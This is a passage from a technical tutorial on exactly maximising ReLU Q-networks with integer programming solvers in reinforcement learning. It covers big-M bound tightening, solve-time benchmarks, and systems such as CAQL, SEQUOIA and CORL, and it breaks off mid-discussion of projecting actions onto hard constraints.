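The solver returns a = 10. It need not go through all the combinations, because the linear relaxation, in which δ₂ and δ₃ may take any value between 0 and 1, can settle the matter. The objective improves when h₂ is low and h₃ is high. The lowest possible h₂ is max(0, a − 3), which is its correct value. The highest possible h₃ is where its two upper limits, a − 5δ₃ and 5δ₃, are equal. That happens at δ₃ = a/10 and gives h₃ = a/2. The relaxed objective is therefore

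a − 2 max(0, a − 3) + 2(a/2) = 2a − 2 max(0, a − 3)

This rises to 6 at a = 3 and stays there up to a = 10, so no action can have a Q-value above 6. The action a = 10 has a Q-value of 6, so it is optimal.

The relaxation gives the bound but not necessarily the best action. Every a from 3 to 10 achieves 6 in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed solution could be a = 3, where the network's output is only 3. The solver still has to find a = 10, either with a quick heuristic or by branching.

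Only the third unit made the relaxation too optimistic. The second unit has a negative weight in the objective, so maximising pushes h₂ down to its correct value even when δ₂ is a fraction. Every unit in an input-convex network behaves this way, so a linear program is enough for those networks.

With the added constraint a ≤ 6, the third unit's sum ranges from −5 to 1, its highest relaxed output is a/6, and the relaxation gives a bound of 4, at a = 3. The best action found so far is a = 3, with a Q-value of 3, so the optimality gap is 1 and the solver has to branch on δ₃. Setting δ₃ = 1 restricts a to between 5 and 6, where the best value is 2. The best value with δ₃ = 0 is 3, so the optimal action is a = 3. Moving the earlier answer of 10 back to the nearest allowed value would have given a = 6, which has a lower Q-value.

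### How loose bounds slow the solver

For an unstable unit, the relaxation allows any output up to

h ≤ U(v − L) / (U − L)

This limit rises as L and U move further from zero. If an engineer skips step 3 in the original example and uses L = −100 and U = 100 for both units, the program still has the right answer, but h₃ can now reach (a + 95)/2 in the relaxation, and the bound rises from 6 to 101. Branching on δ₃ fixes this here. In a network with hundreds of unstable units, the solver may have to branch on many of them before it can discard any part of the search.

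Loose bounds also make it harder to choose where to branch. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) gives the example of a unit with U = 1,000. An output of 1 then needs a δ of only 0.001 in the relaxation, although the unit is on. When many δ variables are close to zero, the relaxed solution gives little indication of which one to branch on first.

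Very large constants can cause numerical errors as well. Solvers accept a 0-1 variable that is within a small tolerance of a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and U = 1,000,000, a unit that the solver counts as off could have an output of 10.

Constants that are too small are more dangerous because they exclude valid actions. If the engineer sets U to 3 instead of 5 for the third unit, the constraints h₃ ≥ a − 5 and h₃ ≤ 3 together rule out every action above 8. The solver then returns a = 8 with a Q-value of 4, and its proof of optimality covers only the actions that remain.

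### Getting tighter bounds

The interval arithmetic in step 3 always gives valid bounds, but they are often loose. A unit's range has the width

U − L = Σ |wⱼ| (uⱼ − lⱼ)

so widths accumulate from layer to layer. With 64 inputs and weights that average 0.1 in size, a unit's range is 6.4 times as wide as those of its inputs. Clipping at zero halves a range that is centred on zero, but the ranges can still triple with each layer.

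The main weakness of interval arithmetic is that it treats a unit's inputs as independent. In the example network, it combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₃, although no single action produces both. It gives the output a range of −14 to 20, but the true range is 0 to 6.

Optimisation-based bound tightening takes these dependencies into account by minimising and maximising each unit's weighted sum subject to the constraints from the earlier layers. Doing this exactly can be as hard as the original problem, so solvers often use the linear relaxation. For the example network, the relaxation bounds Q between −2 and 6. If a further layer contained the unit ReLU(Q + 3), interval arithmetic would bound its sum between −11 and 23, and the unit would need a 0-1 variable. The tighter bounds are 1 and 9, so the unit is always on and the variable is unnecessary.

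The drawback is that this method requires solving two optimisation problems for every unit, which Tsay notes scales poorly with network size. A Q-function adds a difficulty because the bounds depend on the state. An engineer can solve these problems once over all possible states, which gives bounds that are valid everywhere but looser, or solve them again for each decision. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as evaluating the network, so recomputing its bounds for each decision is rarely a problem.

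Even the best possible L and U leave some slack, because the four inequalities use only the weighted sum, not the individual inputs. For example, suppose the unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5. Adding h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂, which always hold, removes the error. The number of possible inequalities like these grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Solvers can add the useful ones during the search as cutting planes, or use formulations of intermediate size, which Fang and Serra describe as larger but moderately stronger. No known formulation is both compact and tight.

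Another approach is to train a network that is easier to optimise. Tsay adds a penalty to the training loss for wide interval bounds, for unstable units, or for the gap between the network and its relaxation at the training points. The bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can tighten them. The penalties cut solve times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with unpenalised training, and accuracy remained competitive. The tests used benchmark functions and a stochastic planning problem, both with fixed training targets. A Q-function's targets change as its estimates change, so the benefit might be smaller.

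Pruning, which sets small weights to zero after training and usually retrains the rest, has a similar effect because every removed weight removes a term from the width formula. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) compared more than 1,000 networks and found speed-ups of one to four orders of magnitude, with the largest gains for the most complex networks. They attribute the speed-ups to smaller programs, fewer 0-1 variables and tighter bounds. Bound tightening helped deep, narrow networks most because the effect compounds from layer to layer. But a pruned network loses some accuracy, and a pruned critic is a different function, so its greedy actions may change.

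### The worst case and typical solve times

A short construction shows why maximising a ReLU network is NP-hard. Consider a list of conditions such as "a₁ is true, or a₂ is false, or a₃ is true". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list is a standard NP-hard problem. Let each variable be an action quantity between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and build Q from two kinds of penalty:

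- For the condition above, subtract ReLU(a₂ − a₁ − a₃). At whole-number values this is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.
- For each variable, subtract ReLU(aᵢ) − ReLU(2aᵢ − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between.

Q is never positive, and its maximum is 0 exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. A method that could quickly maximise every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every such logic problem, which no known method does.

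The most basic exact method solves one linear program for each combination of the 0-1 variables. Ryu and colleagues used a Q-network with 32 units in one layer and 16 in the next. If all 48 units are unstable, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and at a millisecond each, the linear programs would take about 9,000 years. The solver SCIP needed a fraction of a second. The times below are medians in milliseconds.

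| Task | Action quantities | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy method | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 84 |
| Walker2D | 6 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 105 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 263 |
| Ant | 8 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 88 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 71 |

The integer program was roughly 500 to 2,800 times slower than gradient ascent. The difference matters little for one decision an hour, but a great deal when training requires millions of solves. Solve times also varied widely, with a standard deviation on Hopper of 209 milliseconds, more than twice the median. A system with a strict deadline therefore has to allow for slow solves. Ryu and colleagues found that the program took less time to solve when the weights were sparse than when they were dense.

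In theory, more action quantities make the problem harder. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network's output is positive for any input. Enumeration takes time proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs, ℓ is the number of layers, and n reflects the number of units. They prove that this is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture. When the state is fixed, d is the number of action quantities, so doubling it squares the n^((ℓ−1)d) factor.

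Fang and Serra explain the role of the input geometrically. Each unit in the first layer divides the action space in two along a flat boundary, and a space with few dimensions has room for only a limited number of regions. For n units and d action quantities, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. The first layer of the power site's critic has 64 units, and the action has four quantities. That allows at most 679,121 on-off patterns, compared with 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, if the units could switch independently. Solvers benefit because they reach impossible combinations sooner and can abandon them.

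Shengren and colleagues state that their solve time depends only on the size of the Q-network, not on the size of the energy system. The number of units does depend only on the network, but a site with more generators has more action quantities, which could make the search harder even with the same network. The table is only weak evidence either way, because Humanoid had the most action quantities and the shortest solve time, but the weights and allowed action ranges also differed between tasks. The dispatch system needed 17 seconds of computing time in a 30-day test, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 seconds for systems with a policy network.

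Fang and Serra tested whether larger networks are worth the extra solving time by training 1,900 networks to predict the effect of spending on eight advertising channels. Each had two hidden layers of between 10 and 1,000 units, and they pruned up to 90% of the weights. They then used the commercial solver Gurobi to find the best budget according to each network. Solve times rose steadily with network size, but the quality of the decisions levelled off. Of the networks with at least 500 units per layer, only those with 80% or 90% of their weights pruned were among the most accurate for their size.

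A sensible approach is therefore to start with a small critic and enlarge it only if doing so improves its predictions. But Ryu and colleagues suspected that their critic's 48 units were too few to represent the Q-functions of the harder tasks.

### Time limits and gaps

Ryu and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per solve and an optimality gap of 0.0001. They note that a solve that is interrupted often still gives a good action. Fang and Serra allowed 1,000 seconds and a gap of 1%.

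A percentage gap can be misleading for a Q-function, because a Q-value includes costs that the current action barely affects. Ten test days at the power site cost about 94,000 dollars, so a Q-value at the start of a day might be around −9,400 dollars. A 1% gap would let the solver stop up to 94 dollars short of the best action, which may be more than the difference between a good hour's dispatch and a poor one. Setting the gap in dollars, based on the differences in value between actions, is safer.

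Engineers can also guard against a poor result at the time limit by giving the solver a starting action, for example from a policy network or a quick search. If that action satisfies the constraints, running it through the Q-network gives a complete solution to the program. The solver then returns an action with at least as high a Q-value.

### Checking the returned action

After each solve, the system should run the returned action through the original network and compare the output with the solver's objective value. In the example, the network gives 10 − 14 + 10 = 6 for a = 10, which matches. A mismatch beyond rounding error usually means that the translation is wrong or that the solution depends on the solver's tolerances. A common cause is that the program omits the input scaling used in training.

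This check takes almost no computation, but it can't detect excluded actions. With the faulty bound U = 3, the solver returned a = 8 and a value of 4, and the original network also gives 4, so the check passes. An engineer can catch such errors by evaluating the network at many random allowed actions. If any action's Q-value exceeds the solver's proven bound by more than rounding error, the program is wrong. It also helps to solve a few cases again with generous bounds. Neither test checks whether the Q-function itself is right, and the true value of a = 10 could be far below 6.

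### Software

Engineers rarely have to write these constraints by hand. OMLT, which Shengren and colleagues used, converts a trained network into constraints for a general optimisation model. Gurobi Machine Learning does the same for Gurobi, and PySCIPOpt-ML does it for SCIP. Fang and Serra also list JANOS, OCL, MeLOn and MathOptAI.jl.

Many solvers accept indicator constraints, which express a rule such as "if δ = 0, then h ≤ 0" directly. Shengren and colleagues used them in their program. The engineer then doesn't have to choose the big-M constants, but the solver must handle the bounds itself, so tight limits on the action still matter.

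The critic's architecture determines which solvers will work. Like ReLU, leaky ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and they have similar encodings. Convolutional layers can also be encoded, but each filter stands for many units, so even a network with a short description can produce a large program. Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU have no exact linear encoding, so they require a nonlinear solver such as MAiNGO, and the resulting problems are usually harder to solve. Choosing ReLU before training is easier than replacing a smooth critic later.

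### Keeping the network out of the program

For networks too large to encode, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, keep the network and the integer program separate. The method, published in November 2025, makes two copies of the decision. The integer program controls x, which must satisfy the ordinary constraints, and a gradient method adjusts u, which is the input to the network. A penalty pulls the two copies together:

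λᵀ(u − x) + (ρ/2) ‖u − x‖²

In each round, a solver finds the best x for the current u, a gradient method improves u for the current x, and the algorithm then updates the multipliers λ by adding ρ(u − x). If u is larger than x, this raises λ, which makes a large u less favourable and a large x more favourable in the next round. The process stops when u and x agree to within 0.0001 or after 50 rounds. The integer program never contains the network, so its size does not depend on the number of units.

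The main test was to adjust the chemistry of water samples, within a budget, so that a classifier would judge as many as possible drinkable. With 100 samples, the method took under 90 seconds even for a 64 × 512 network, meaning 64 layers of 512 units. The standard encoding, built with PySCIPOpt-ML, ran out of memory or time on anything larger than 6 × 128. For 500 samples and a 64 × 512 network, the standard encoding had 5.9 million variables and 7.8 million constraints, and the solver SCIP had not finished after two hours. Where both methods finished, Zeng and colleagues report that the solutions were nearly identical in quality and that their method was roughly 10 to 280 times faster. Only 40% of runs with the smallest network converged within 50 rounds.

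This method is a fast and powerful way to search large networks, but it does not perform exact maximisation because it does not prove that its solution is optimal. Its convergence theorem assumes that the network's contribution to the cost is convex and smooth, which is not true of a general ReLU network. Even under that assumption, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. In the hand-worked example, a = 3 is such a point. The method could stop there, and it provides no bound that would show that a = 10 has twice the Q-value.

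## Using the solver during training

A solver can also compute the maximum over actions in the training targets. Using the true maximum in every target requires one solve per transition in each batch.

Xu and colleagues give an example of how many solves training can require. Their algorithm, SEQUOIA, takes one training step after each simulated decision. With E episodes of H steps and batches of M transitions, computing the targets requires E × H × M solves. Even 1,000 episodes of 20 steps with batches of 32 would require 640,000 solves. Choosing the actions takes at most 20,000 more, so nearly all the solves are for the targets.

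### The training loop

In CAQL, the algorithm of Ryu and colleagues, training proceeds as follows:

1. Run one episode with a policy network μ, adding random noise to its actions, and store the transitions.
2. Draw a batch of 64 stored transitions (s, a, r, s′).
3. For each one, solve the integer program for the next state s′ to find the action a* with the highest Q-value.
4. Form the target r + γ Q_target(s′, a*), where Q_target is the target network.
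5. Move the Q-values of the batch towards their targets.
6. Adjust μ so that the Q-values of its actions come closer to those of a*.
7. Move the target network slightly towards the Q-network and return to step 2. After 20 batches, start a new episode with less noise.

Step 4 evaluates a* with a different network from the one used to select it. This technique, called double Q-learning, is meant to guard against overestimation. The policy network is optional and only saves time when the system acts.

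On Hopper, 200,000 training steps with batches of 64 require 12.8 million solves. At the median solve time of 84 milliseconds, these would take about 12 days on a single processor, compared with about 20 minutes for gradient ascent. The solves within a batch are independent, so a cluster can run them in parallel. On most tasks, solves were slowest at the start of training. Ryu and colleagues suspect that this is because the network's weights become sparser as it learns.

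### Looser and fewer solves

CAQL has three ways to reduce this work. The most useful is dynamic tolerance, which lets the solver stop with a large optimality gap early in training and tightens the gap later. An estimate that is wrong by hundreds of dollars doesn't need a target that is accurate to the cent. The permitted gap at training step t is

τ = k₁ · k₂ᵗ · average of | r + γ Q_target(s′, μ(s′)) − Q(s, a) |

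The average, taken over the batch, measures how far the Q-values are from their targets. Computing it with the true maximum would require the solves that the method is meant to shorten, so the policy network's action is used in place of a*. The constant k₂ is slightly below 1, so the permitted gap shrinks towards zero even if the errors stay large. If k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.999 and the average error is 50 dollars at the start, the solver may stop once its best solution is within 50 dollars of its bound. After 1,000 steps, with an average error of 10 dollars, the permitted gap is about 3.70 dollars.

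Ryu and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed gap of 0.0001. The first column shows the limits on each motor command, and returns are means and standard deviations.

| Task | Return, fixed gap | Return, dynamic gap | Median solve, fixed (ms) | Median solve, dynamic (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah [−0.5, 0.5] | 718.6 ± 199.9 | 764.5 ± 132.9 | 263.5 | 118.5 |
| Ant [−0.1, 0.1] | 402.3 ± 27.4 | 404.9 ± 27.7 | 80.7 | 40.3 |
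| Ant [−0.25, 0.25] | 413.1 ± 60.0 | 424.9 ± 60.9 | 87.6 | 62.0 |
| Humanoid [−0.1, 0.1] | 405.7 ± 112.5 | 475.0 ± 173.4 | 145.7 | 29.1 |
| Humanoid [−0.25, 0.25] | 460.2 ± 143.2 | 410.1 ± 174.4 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

Using a looser solver tolerance early in training raised the mean return in four of the five settings, but every change was small compared with the spread between runs. The time saving was clearer, with median solve time falling by 29% to 80%. Dynamic tolerances also helped gradient ascent on Hopper, raising its return from 371 with a fixed tight tolerance to between 441 and 460 and cutting the number of steps by more than half. Keeping the tolerance loose throughout training lowered the return on Humanoid from 690 to 500.

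Dual filtering skips solves whose result would hardly matter. It relaxes the ReLU units to get a quick upper bound on the maximum Q-value in the next state, without using a solver. Suppose the power site's current estimate Q(s, a) is −9,000 dollars, the reward is −400, and the bound for the next state is −8,700. With γ = 0.995, the target cannot exceed −400 − 0.995 × 8,700 = −9,056.50, which is below the current estimate.

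Ryu and colleagues derived the method for a loss that penalises an estimate only when it is below its target. Under that loss, the transition adds no penalty, whatever its exact target. With the more usual squared error, CAQL uses the bound in place of the maximum. If the true maximum is −8,800, the correct target is −9,156, so using the bound moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves it about 100 dollars too high.

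In tests with gradient ascent, filtering removed between 3% and 27% of the maximisations. Ryu and colleagues describe the resulting performance as similar, but the return fell from 703 to 514 on Humanoid and from 370 to 275 on Ant, where filtering had removed only 3% of the maximisations. Standard deviations were roughly 90 to 160, so some of the decline may be chance.

Clustering groups similar next states and solves only for one state c in each group. If a_c is the best action there, the approximation for another state s′ in the group is

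max_a Q(s′, a) ≈ Q(c, a_c) + ∇_s Q(c, a_c) · (s′ − c)

This formula accounts for how the value of a_c changes with the state, but not for whether another action has become better. On a single flat facet of the network, it gives the exact Q-value of a_c in s′. If a_c is still allowed in s′, that value is at most the true maximum. At the power site, a_c might not be allowed, because the feasible set depends on demand and the previous generator outputs.

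Filtering and clustering together removed 80% of the maximisations on Pendulum, where the action is a single number, and the return barely changed (−147 instead of −145). On HalfCheetah, with larger clusters, they removed 49% of the maximisations and nearly halved the return, from 849 to 445. Ryu and colleagues recommend dynamic tolerance by default and treat filtering and clustering as trade-offs between speed and performance.

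### Exact maxima against approximate ones

The main CAQL experiment used six simulated tasks with different limits on the motor commands, for a total of 14 settings. To keep the integer programs manageable, Ryu and colleagues cut episodes from the usual 1,000 steps to 200 and kept the Q-network at 32 × 16. They also left out the full action range on the four harder robots because solving took too long.

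Each entry below gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return with the best training settings found. The last column shows the best result from three methods that train a policy network: DDPG, TD3, and SAC. SAC rewards its policy for randomness as well as high value.

| Task and limit on each command | Exact solver | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy method | Best policy-network method |
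|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, ±0.66 | −340 ± 158 | −342 ± 152 | −395 ± 247 | −407 ± 180 |
| Pendulum, ±1 | −236 ± 123 | −237 ± 136 | −236 ± 116 | −253 ± 163 |
| Pendulum, ±2 | −143 ± 161 | −146 ± 136 | −145 ± 209 | −142 ± 196 |
| Hopper, ±0.25 | 343 ± 63 | 330 ± 59 | 277 ± 97 | 309 ± 73 |
| Hopper, ±0.5 | 412 ± 115 | 342 ± 140 | 343 ± 142 | 309 ± 96 |
| Hopper, ±1 | 460 ± 145 | 428 ± 151 | 417 ± 145 | 396 ± 133 |
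| Walker2D, ±0.25 | 276 ± 119 | 286 ± 98 | 284 ± 105 | 284 ± 115 |
| Walker2D, ±0.5 | 289 ± 118 | 296 ± 114 | 305 ± 116 | 287 ± 128 |
| HalfCheetah, ±0.25 | 395 ± 44 | 337 ± 60 | 339 ± 138 | 331 ± 99 |
| HalfCheetah, ±0.5 | 719 ± 200 | 736 ± 123 | 687 ± 224 | 615 ± 69 |
| Ant, ±0.1 | 402 ± 27 | 406 ± 33 | 378 ± 40 | 374 ± 36 |
| Ant, ±0.25 | 413 ± 60 | 443 ± 66 | 451 ± 55 | 472 ± 62 |
| Humanoid, ±0.1 | 406 ± 113 | 432 ± 245 | 397 ± 146 | 494 ± 182 |
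| Humanoid, ±0.25 | 460 ± 143 | 623 ± 158 | 530 ± 180 | 582 ± 177 |

At least one version of CAQL beat all three policy-network methods in 11 of the 14 settings. The exact version was the best CAQL version in seven: all the Pendulum and Hopper settings, and HalfCheetah with the tighter limit. It did better than gradient ascent on Hopper [−0.5, 0.5], with 411.7 ± 115.2 against 341.7 ± 139.9, but worse on Humanoid [−0.25, 0.25], with 460.2 ± 143.2 against 622.8 ± 158.1.

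With ten runs per method, the Hopper difference of 70 is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The Humanoid loss and the win on the tighter HalfCheetah setting are each about 2.4 standard errors. The averages over all 32 combinations of training settings that Ryu and colleagues tried are better evidence for Hopper. In these averages, the exact version beat gradient ascent by 82 to 110 points at every action range, so exact targets seem to have made training on Hopper less dependent on careful tuning. On Humanoid [−0.25, 0.25], the exact version still did worse on average, scoring 267 against 364 for gradient ascent.

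Ryu and colleagues blame the small network for such losses, and conjecture that finding the true maximum of an inaccurate function impeded learning. Humanoid's state contains 376 numbers, which feed into a first layer of 32 units, so the network was probably inaccurate. But the gradient-ascent version used a network of the same size, so inaccuracy alone can't explain the difference. The conjecture holds only if exact maximisation does more harm than a weak search when the Q-function is inaccurate. Nobody tested this by giving the solver a larger network. Ryu and colleagues used only gradient ascent when they trained networks of up to 400 × 300 units on full-length episodes, where they matched or beat the best competing method in nearly every setting.

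This experiment used the solver only to compute training targets. The policy network μ chose the actions that the robots carried out, both to collect data and to measure returns. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether using the solver to choose those actions would have done better or worse.

The policy network may also have failed to use what the solver found. Its loss for each state is

( Q(s′, a*) − Q(s′, μ(s′)) )²

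The solver's action enters this loss only through its Q-value, so the gradient is the same local slope that trains an ordinary policy network, scaled by how far μ's Q-value falls below the solver's. In the earlier battery example, μ would still stop at 30 kW, even though the solver had found the higher peak at 90 kW. A loss on the distance between μ(s′) and a* would have pulled μ towards 90 kW.

### Choosing whom to visit

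Xu and colleagues also put the solver in the targets, but they use it for the final decisions too. Their problems are restless bandits, in which many separate processes keep changing whether or not anyone acts on them. Here each process is a person in a health programme, with one of four levels of engagement. Every day the programme chooses an action that affects some of these people, and the reward depends on everyone's level. There are four versions:

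- Information campaigns each reach several people, and the effects of several campaigns on one person combine in a nonlinear way.
- Workers and patients are available only at certain times, and each visit needs two workers whose times match the patient's.
- Each worker has limited capacity, and some patients take up more of it than others.
- One worker travels along a network based on the London Underground and can treat only people along the route, which must end where it began.

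Xu and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known, so they can generate training data with little computation before the main loop starts. In this warm start, they first fit the Q-network to the immediate reward alone. The solver then finds actions that maximise this estimate, and the network begins to learn their long-term values. They also change these actions at random to make the training data more varied.

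Some of the changed actions break the constraints, for example by treating more people than the budget allows. The simulator can still compute what would happen, because each person's level changes independently of the others. Such examples are useful when feasible actions are rare or all look alike. The network doesn't need to learn which actions are forbidden, since the solver enforces the constraints.

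SEQUOIA also stores solutions. While the target network stays fixed, the same next state always has the same maximum, so when a transition is drawn again from the 10,000 in memory, the stored solution can be reused. Unlike clustering, this saves work without approximation.

A shortcut in the route problem changes the targets. During training, Xu and colleagues kept the budget but dropped the requirement that the chosen people lie on a valid route. With 100 people, this reduced the integer program from 14,740 variables and 4,043 constraints to 100 variables and one constraint, not counting those for the neural network. The solver still finds an exact maximum, but over a larger set of actions. That maximum is at least as high as the maximum over valid routes, so the targets can include value from the next state that no valid route could achieve.

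SEQUOIA outperformed existing methods by an average of 24.8% across the four problems, in tests with 20, 40 and 100 people. The main methods it was compared with maximised only the next day's reward, by using a solver, sampling 100 actions, or building an action one piece at a time. Xu and colleagues designed the simulator so that such short-sighted policies would not be optimal. The gain is therefore good evidence that planning ahead helps in problems that require it, but much weaker evidence that the maximisation has to be exact.

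A separate test examined the final choice more directly by keeping SEQUOIA's trained Q-network but replacing the solver with greedy construction, which repeatedly adds the piece of the action that raises the Q-value most. Even on the capacity problem, where greedy construction did best, it scored 12.1% below the solver on average. The CAQL experiment instead varied the maximisation in the targets and always used a policy network for the final choice.

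Greedy construction can miss the best action when pieces work best together. Suppose the programme can run three campaigns. For one group, a single campaign raises the chance of improvement by 1 percentage point, two raise it by 3 in total, and three raise it by 40 in total. Campaigns for other groups add 5 points each. Greedy construction chooses a 5-point campaign all three times and ends with 15 points instead of 40.

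A better heuristic can still beat the solver when time is short. Xu and colleagues let each yes-or-no choice take any value between 0 and 1, found a locally good solution with the nonlinear optimiser IPOPT, and sampled complete actions using the resulting values as probabilities. On the capacity problem, this found significantly better actions than Gurobi in the same time. Gurobi would eventually find an action with the highest Q-value, but it loses that advantage if it runs out of time.

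Training took 25.5 minutes with 20 people and nearly eight hours (475 minutes) with 100 people. These runs used two hidden layers of 32 units and only 100 episodes, a tenth of the number in the 640,000-solve example. Layers of 128 units made training about ten times slower.

### Earlier systems without a solve per target

Two earlier systems used a solver to choose actions but avoided it in the targets. In 2020, Delarue, Anderson and Tjandraatmadja, in *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, applied this approach to vehicle routing. A vehicle with limited capacity must serve every city on a map in as many trips as it needs, with the shortest total distance. The state is the set of cities not yet visited, and one action is a complete trip. A small network V estimates the distance still to travel from each state, and the solver chooses the trip that minimises

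length of the trip + V(cities that remain)

To train V, the system runs the current policy until it has served every city and uses the distance travelled from each state onward as the target. Without bootstrapping, the targets need no maximisation or minimisation, but the solver still has to choose every trip in those runs. With 21 cities and 16 hidden units, one round of 250 runs takes about two hours with SCIP or 15 minutes with Gurobi, without parallelism.

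On 50 standard problems with 32 to 78 cities, the system's routes were on average 1.7% longer than those from OR-Tools, Google's specialised routing software. The system learns a new value function for each map, whereas the other learned methods in the comparison train once and apply the result to many maps. When V falls below a known lower limit, such as the distance needed to serve the farthest remaining city, Delarue and colleagues also raise it to that limit, so that the solver doesn't choose an action because of an impossibly low estimate.

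*Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to uncertain rewards. The system decides how much stock to ship from a supplier to warehouses and shops before demand is known. It samples several possible demands and chooses the shipment with the highest immediate profit plus discounted future value, averaged over those demands. As in the routing system, the training targets are summed rewards from simulation.

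They chose a state value V over a Q-function partly because V has fewer inputs. If stock can move between any two of 21 sites, a Q-network needs 441 additional inputs for the shipments, and so might need more units. V also lets the program include the known costs and prices directly. But the program needs a copy of the network for every sampled demand. With three samples and two layers of 64 units, it needs up to 384 on-off variables. A Q-function of the same size would need at most 128, because its output is already an average over demand. A solver can also use a Q-function without a model of how actions change the state.

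Across seven simulated supply chains, the system earned 14.7% more on average than the best competing reinforcement learning method. In the supply chain where the supplier never ran short, it did about as well as a simple rule that restocks whenever inventory falls below a set level. Each decision took between 0.04 and 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds or less for the policy network trained with PPO.

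Early in training, though, the system did much worse than its competitors. Harsha and colleagues attribute this to optimising over a poorly trained critic, and performance recovered as the critic improved. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) groups the routing, inventory and SEQUOIA studies together and warns that greedy optimisation over an approximate value function may amplify its errors. The bad start was tolerable because Harsha and colleagues trained in simulation, but on a working site those early decisions would have cost money.

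The four systems use the solver in different places:

| System | Training targets | Actions while collecting data | Actions in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | Solver | Policy network with noise | Policy network |
| Xu and colleagues | Solver | Solver, or random | Solver |
| Delarue and colleagues | Summed distances | Solver | Solver |
| Harsha and colleagues | Summed rewards | Solver, or random | Solver |

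Training on summed rewards avoids most of the solver calls but loses the advantages of bootstrapping. For example, a Q-function trained on summed rewards from an older control system's logs would estimate only the value of that system's decisions.

### Training the program instead of the critic

More recent work keeps the critic out of the integer program. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (Hoppe, Baty and colleagues, 2025) puts the solver inside the policy. A neural network scores the parts of an action, and the solver turns the scores into a feasible action. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) describes the training algorithm, which changes the scores at random several times, has the critic evaluate the resulting actions, and adjusts the network towards an average that favours the better ones. The critic only evaluates finished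 actions, so it can be large or have smooth activation functions without making the solver's problem harder. Hoppe and colleagues report improvements of up to 92% over ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation learning on problems where decisions affect later ones.

*CORL* (Anand, Aarekol and colleagues, December 2025) goes further and tunes the integer program itself. Many organisations already schedule their operations with such a program, using approximate costs and forecasts. *CORL* adjusts the program's coefficients to lower the actual cost of its decisions, whereas the usual remedy is to make the approximations more accurate. The adjusted program doesn't have to predict costs correctly as long as it ranks the best action first in every state.

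The difficulty is that a small change in a coefficient usually leaves the chosen action unchanged, and occasionally makes it jump. Gradient methods cannot learn from such a policy, so CORL makes the choice random during training, using the tree that branch and bound has already built. Each complete solution in the tree has a cost, and each discarded branch has a lower bound on its cost. CORL picks one of them, k, with a probability proportional to

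exp(−β × cost or bound of k)

where a larger β favours cheap options more strongly. Suppose the tree contains solutions that cost 100 and 102 and a discarded branch with a bound of 103. With β = 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If CORL picks the branch, it draws one of the actions in it, either uniformly or from those closest to the relaxed solution.

These probabilities change smoothly with the coefficients almost everywhere. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training adjusts the coefficients to make that action more likely. The critic is again a neural network, and its errors can still push the coefficients in the wrong direction. But the solver never optimises over the critic, so it can't search for the action whose value the critic overestimates most.

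Anand and colleagues tested CORL only on a small, randomly generated problem, with five random seeds. Costs fell and levelled off with both ways of drawing actions from a branch, and drawing from the closest actions worked better early on. As training went on, the trees shrank to a single option, and the system then stopped exploring and learning. They did not compare CORL with a solver that maximises a learned Q-function, so the experiment can't show which approach gives better decisions. CORL also has to run a solver for every decision during training. It currently handles constraints by penalising violations, which would not be enough for a limit that the power site must never exceed.

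## Using the solver only at deployment, with hard constraints

An engineer can also train with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm and use the solver only at deployment. Each decision then needs a single solve, and the solver can enforce constraints that a policy network learns to satisfy only approximately. Several energy and supply-chain studies use this design mainly to enforce such constraints.

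### Penalty, projection and constrained maximisation

Take two action quantities, each between 0 and 1, with a shared limit a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and the estimate

Q(a) = 3a₁ + a₂

Without the limit, the best action is (1, 1), worth 4. Suppose the policy network proposes it.

One way to impose the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training. If the decision is a one-off, so that Q is simply the reward, a penalty of c per unit of excess changes the objective to

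3a₁ + a₂ − c · max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

With c = 0.5, the action (1, 1) breaks the limit but still scores 3.5, while the best allowed action scores 3. Any c above 1 makes the allowed action (1, 0) the best. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the best action exceeds the limit by 1/(2c) for any c above 0.5, so a larger c shrinks the violation but never removes it. Even a well-chosen penalty only changes what the network learns, so the network can still output an action such as (1, 0.03), which is close to the best action but breaks the limit.

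Projection leaves the network alone and replaces its output with the nearest allowed action:

minimise over a in F(s): ‖a − μ(s)‖²

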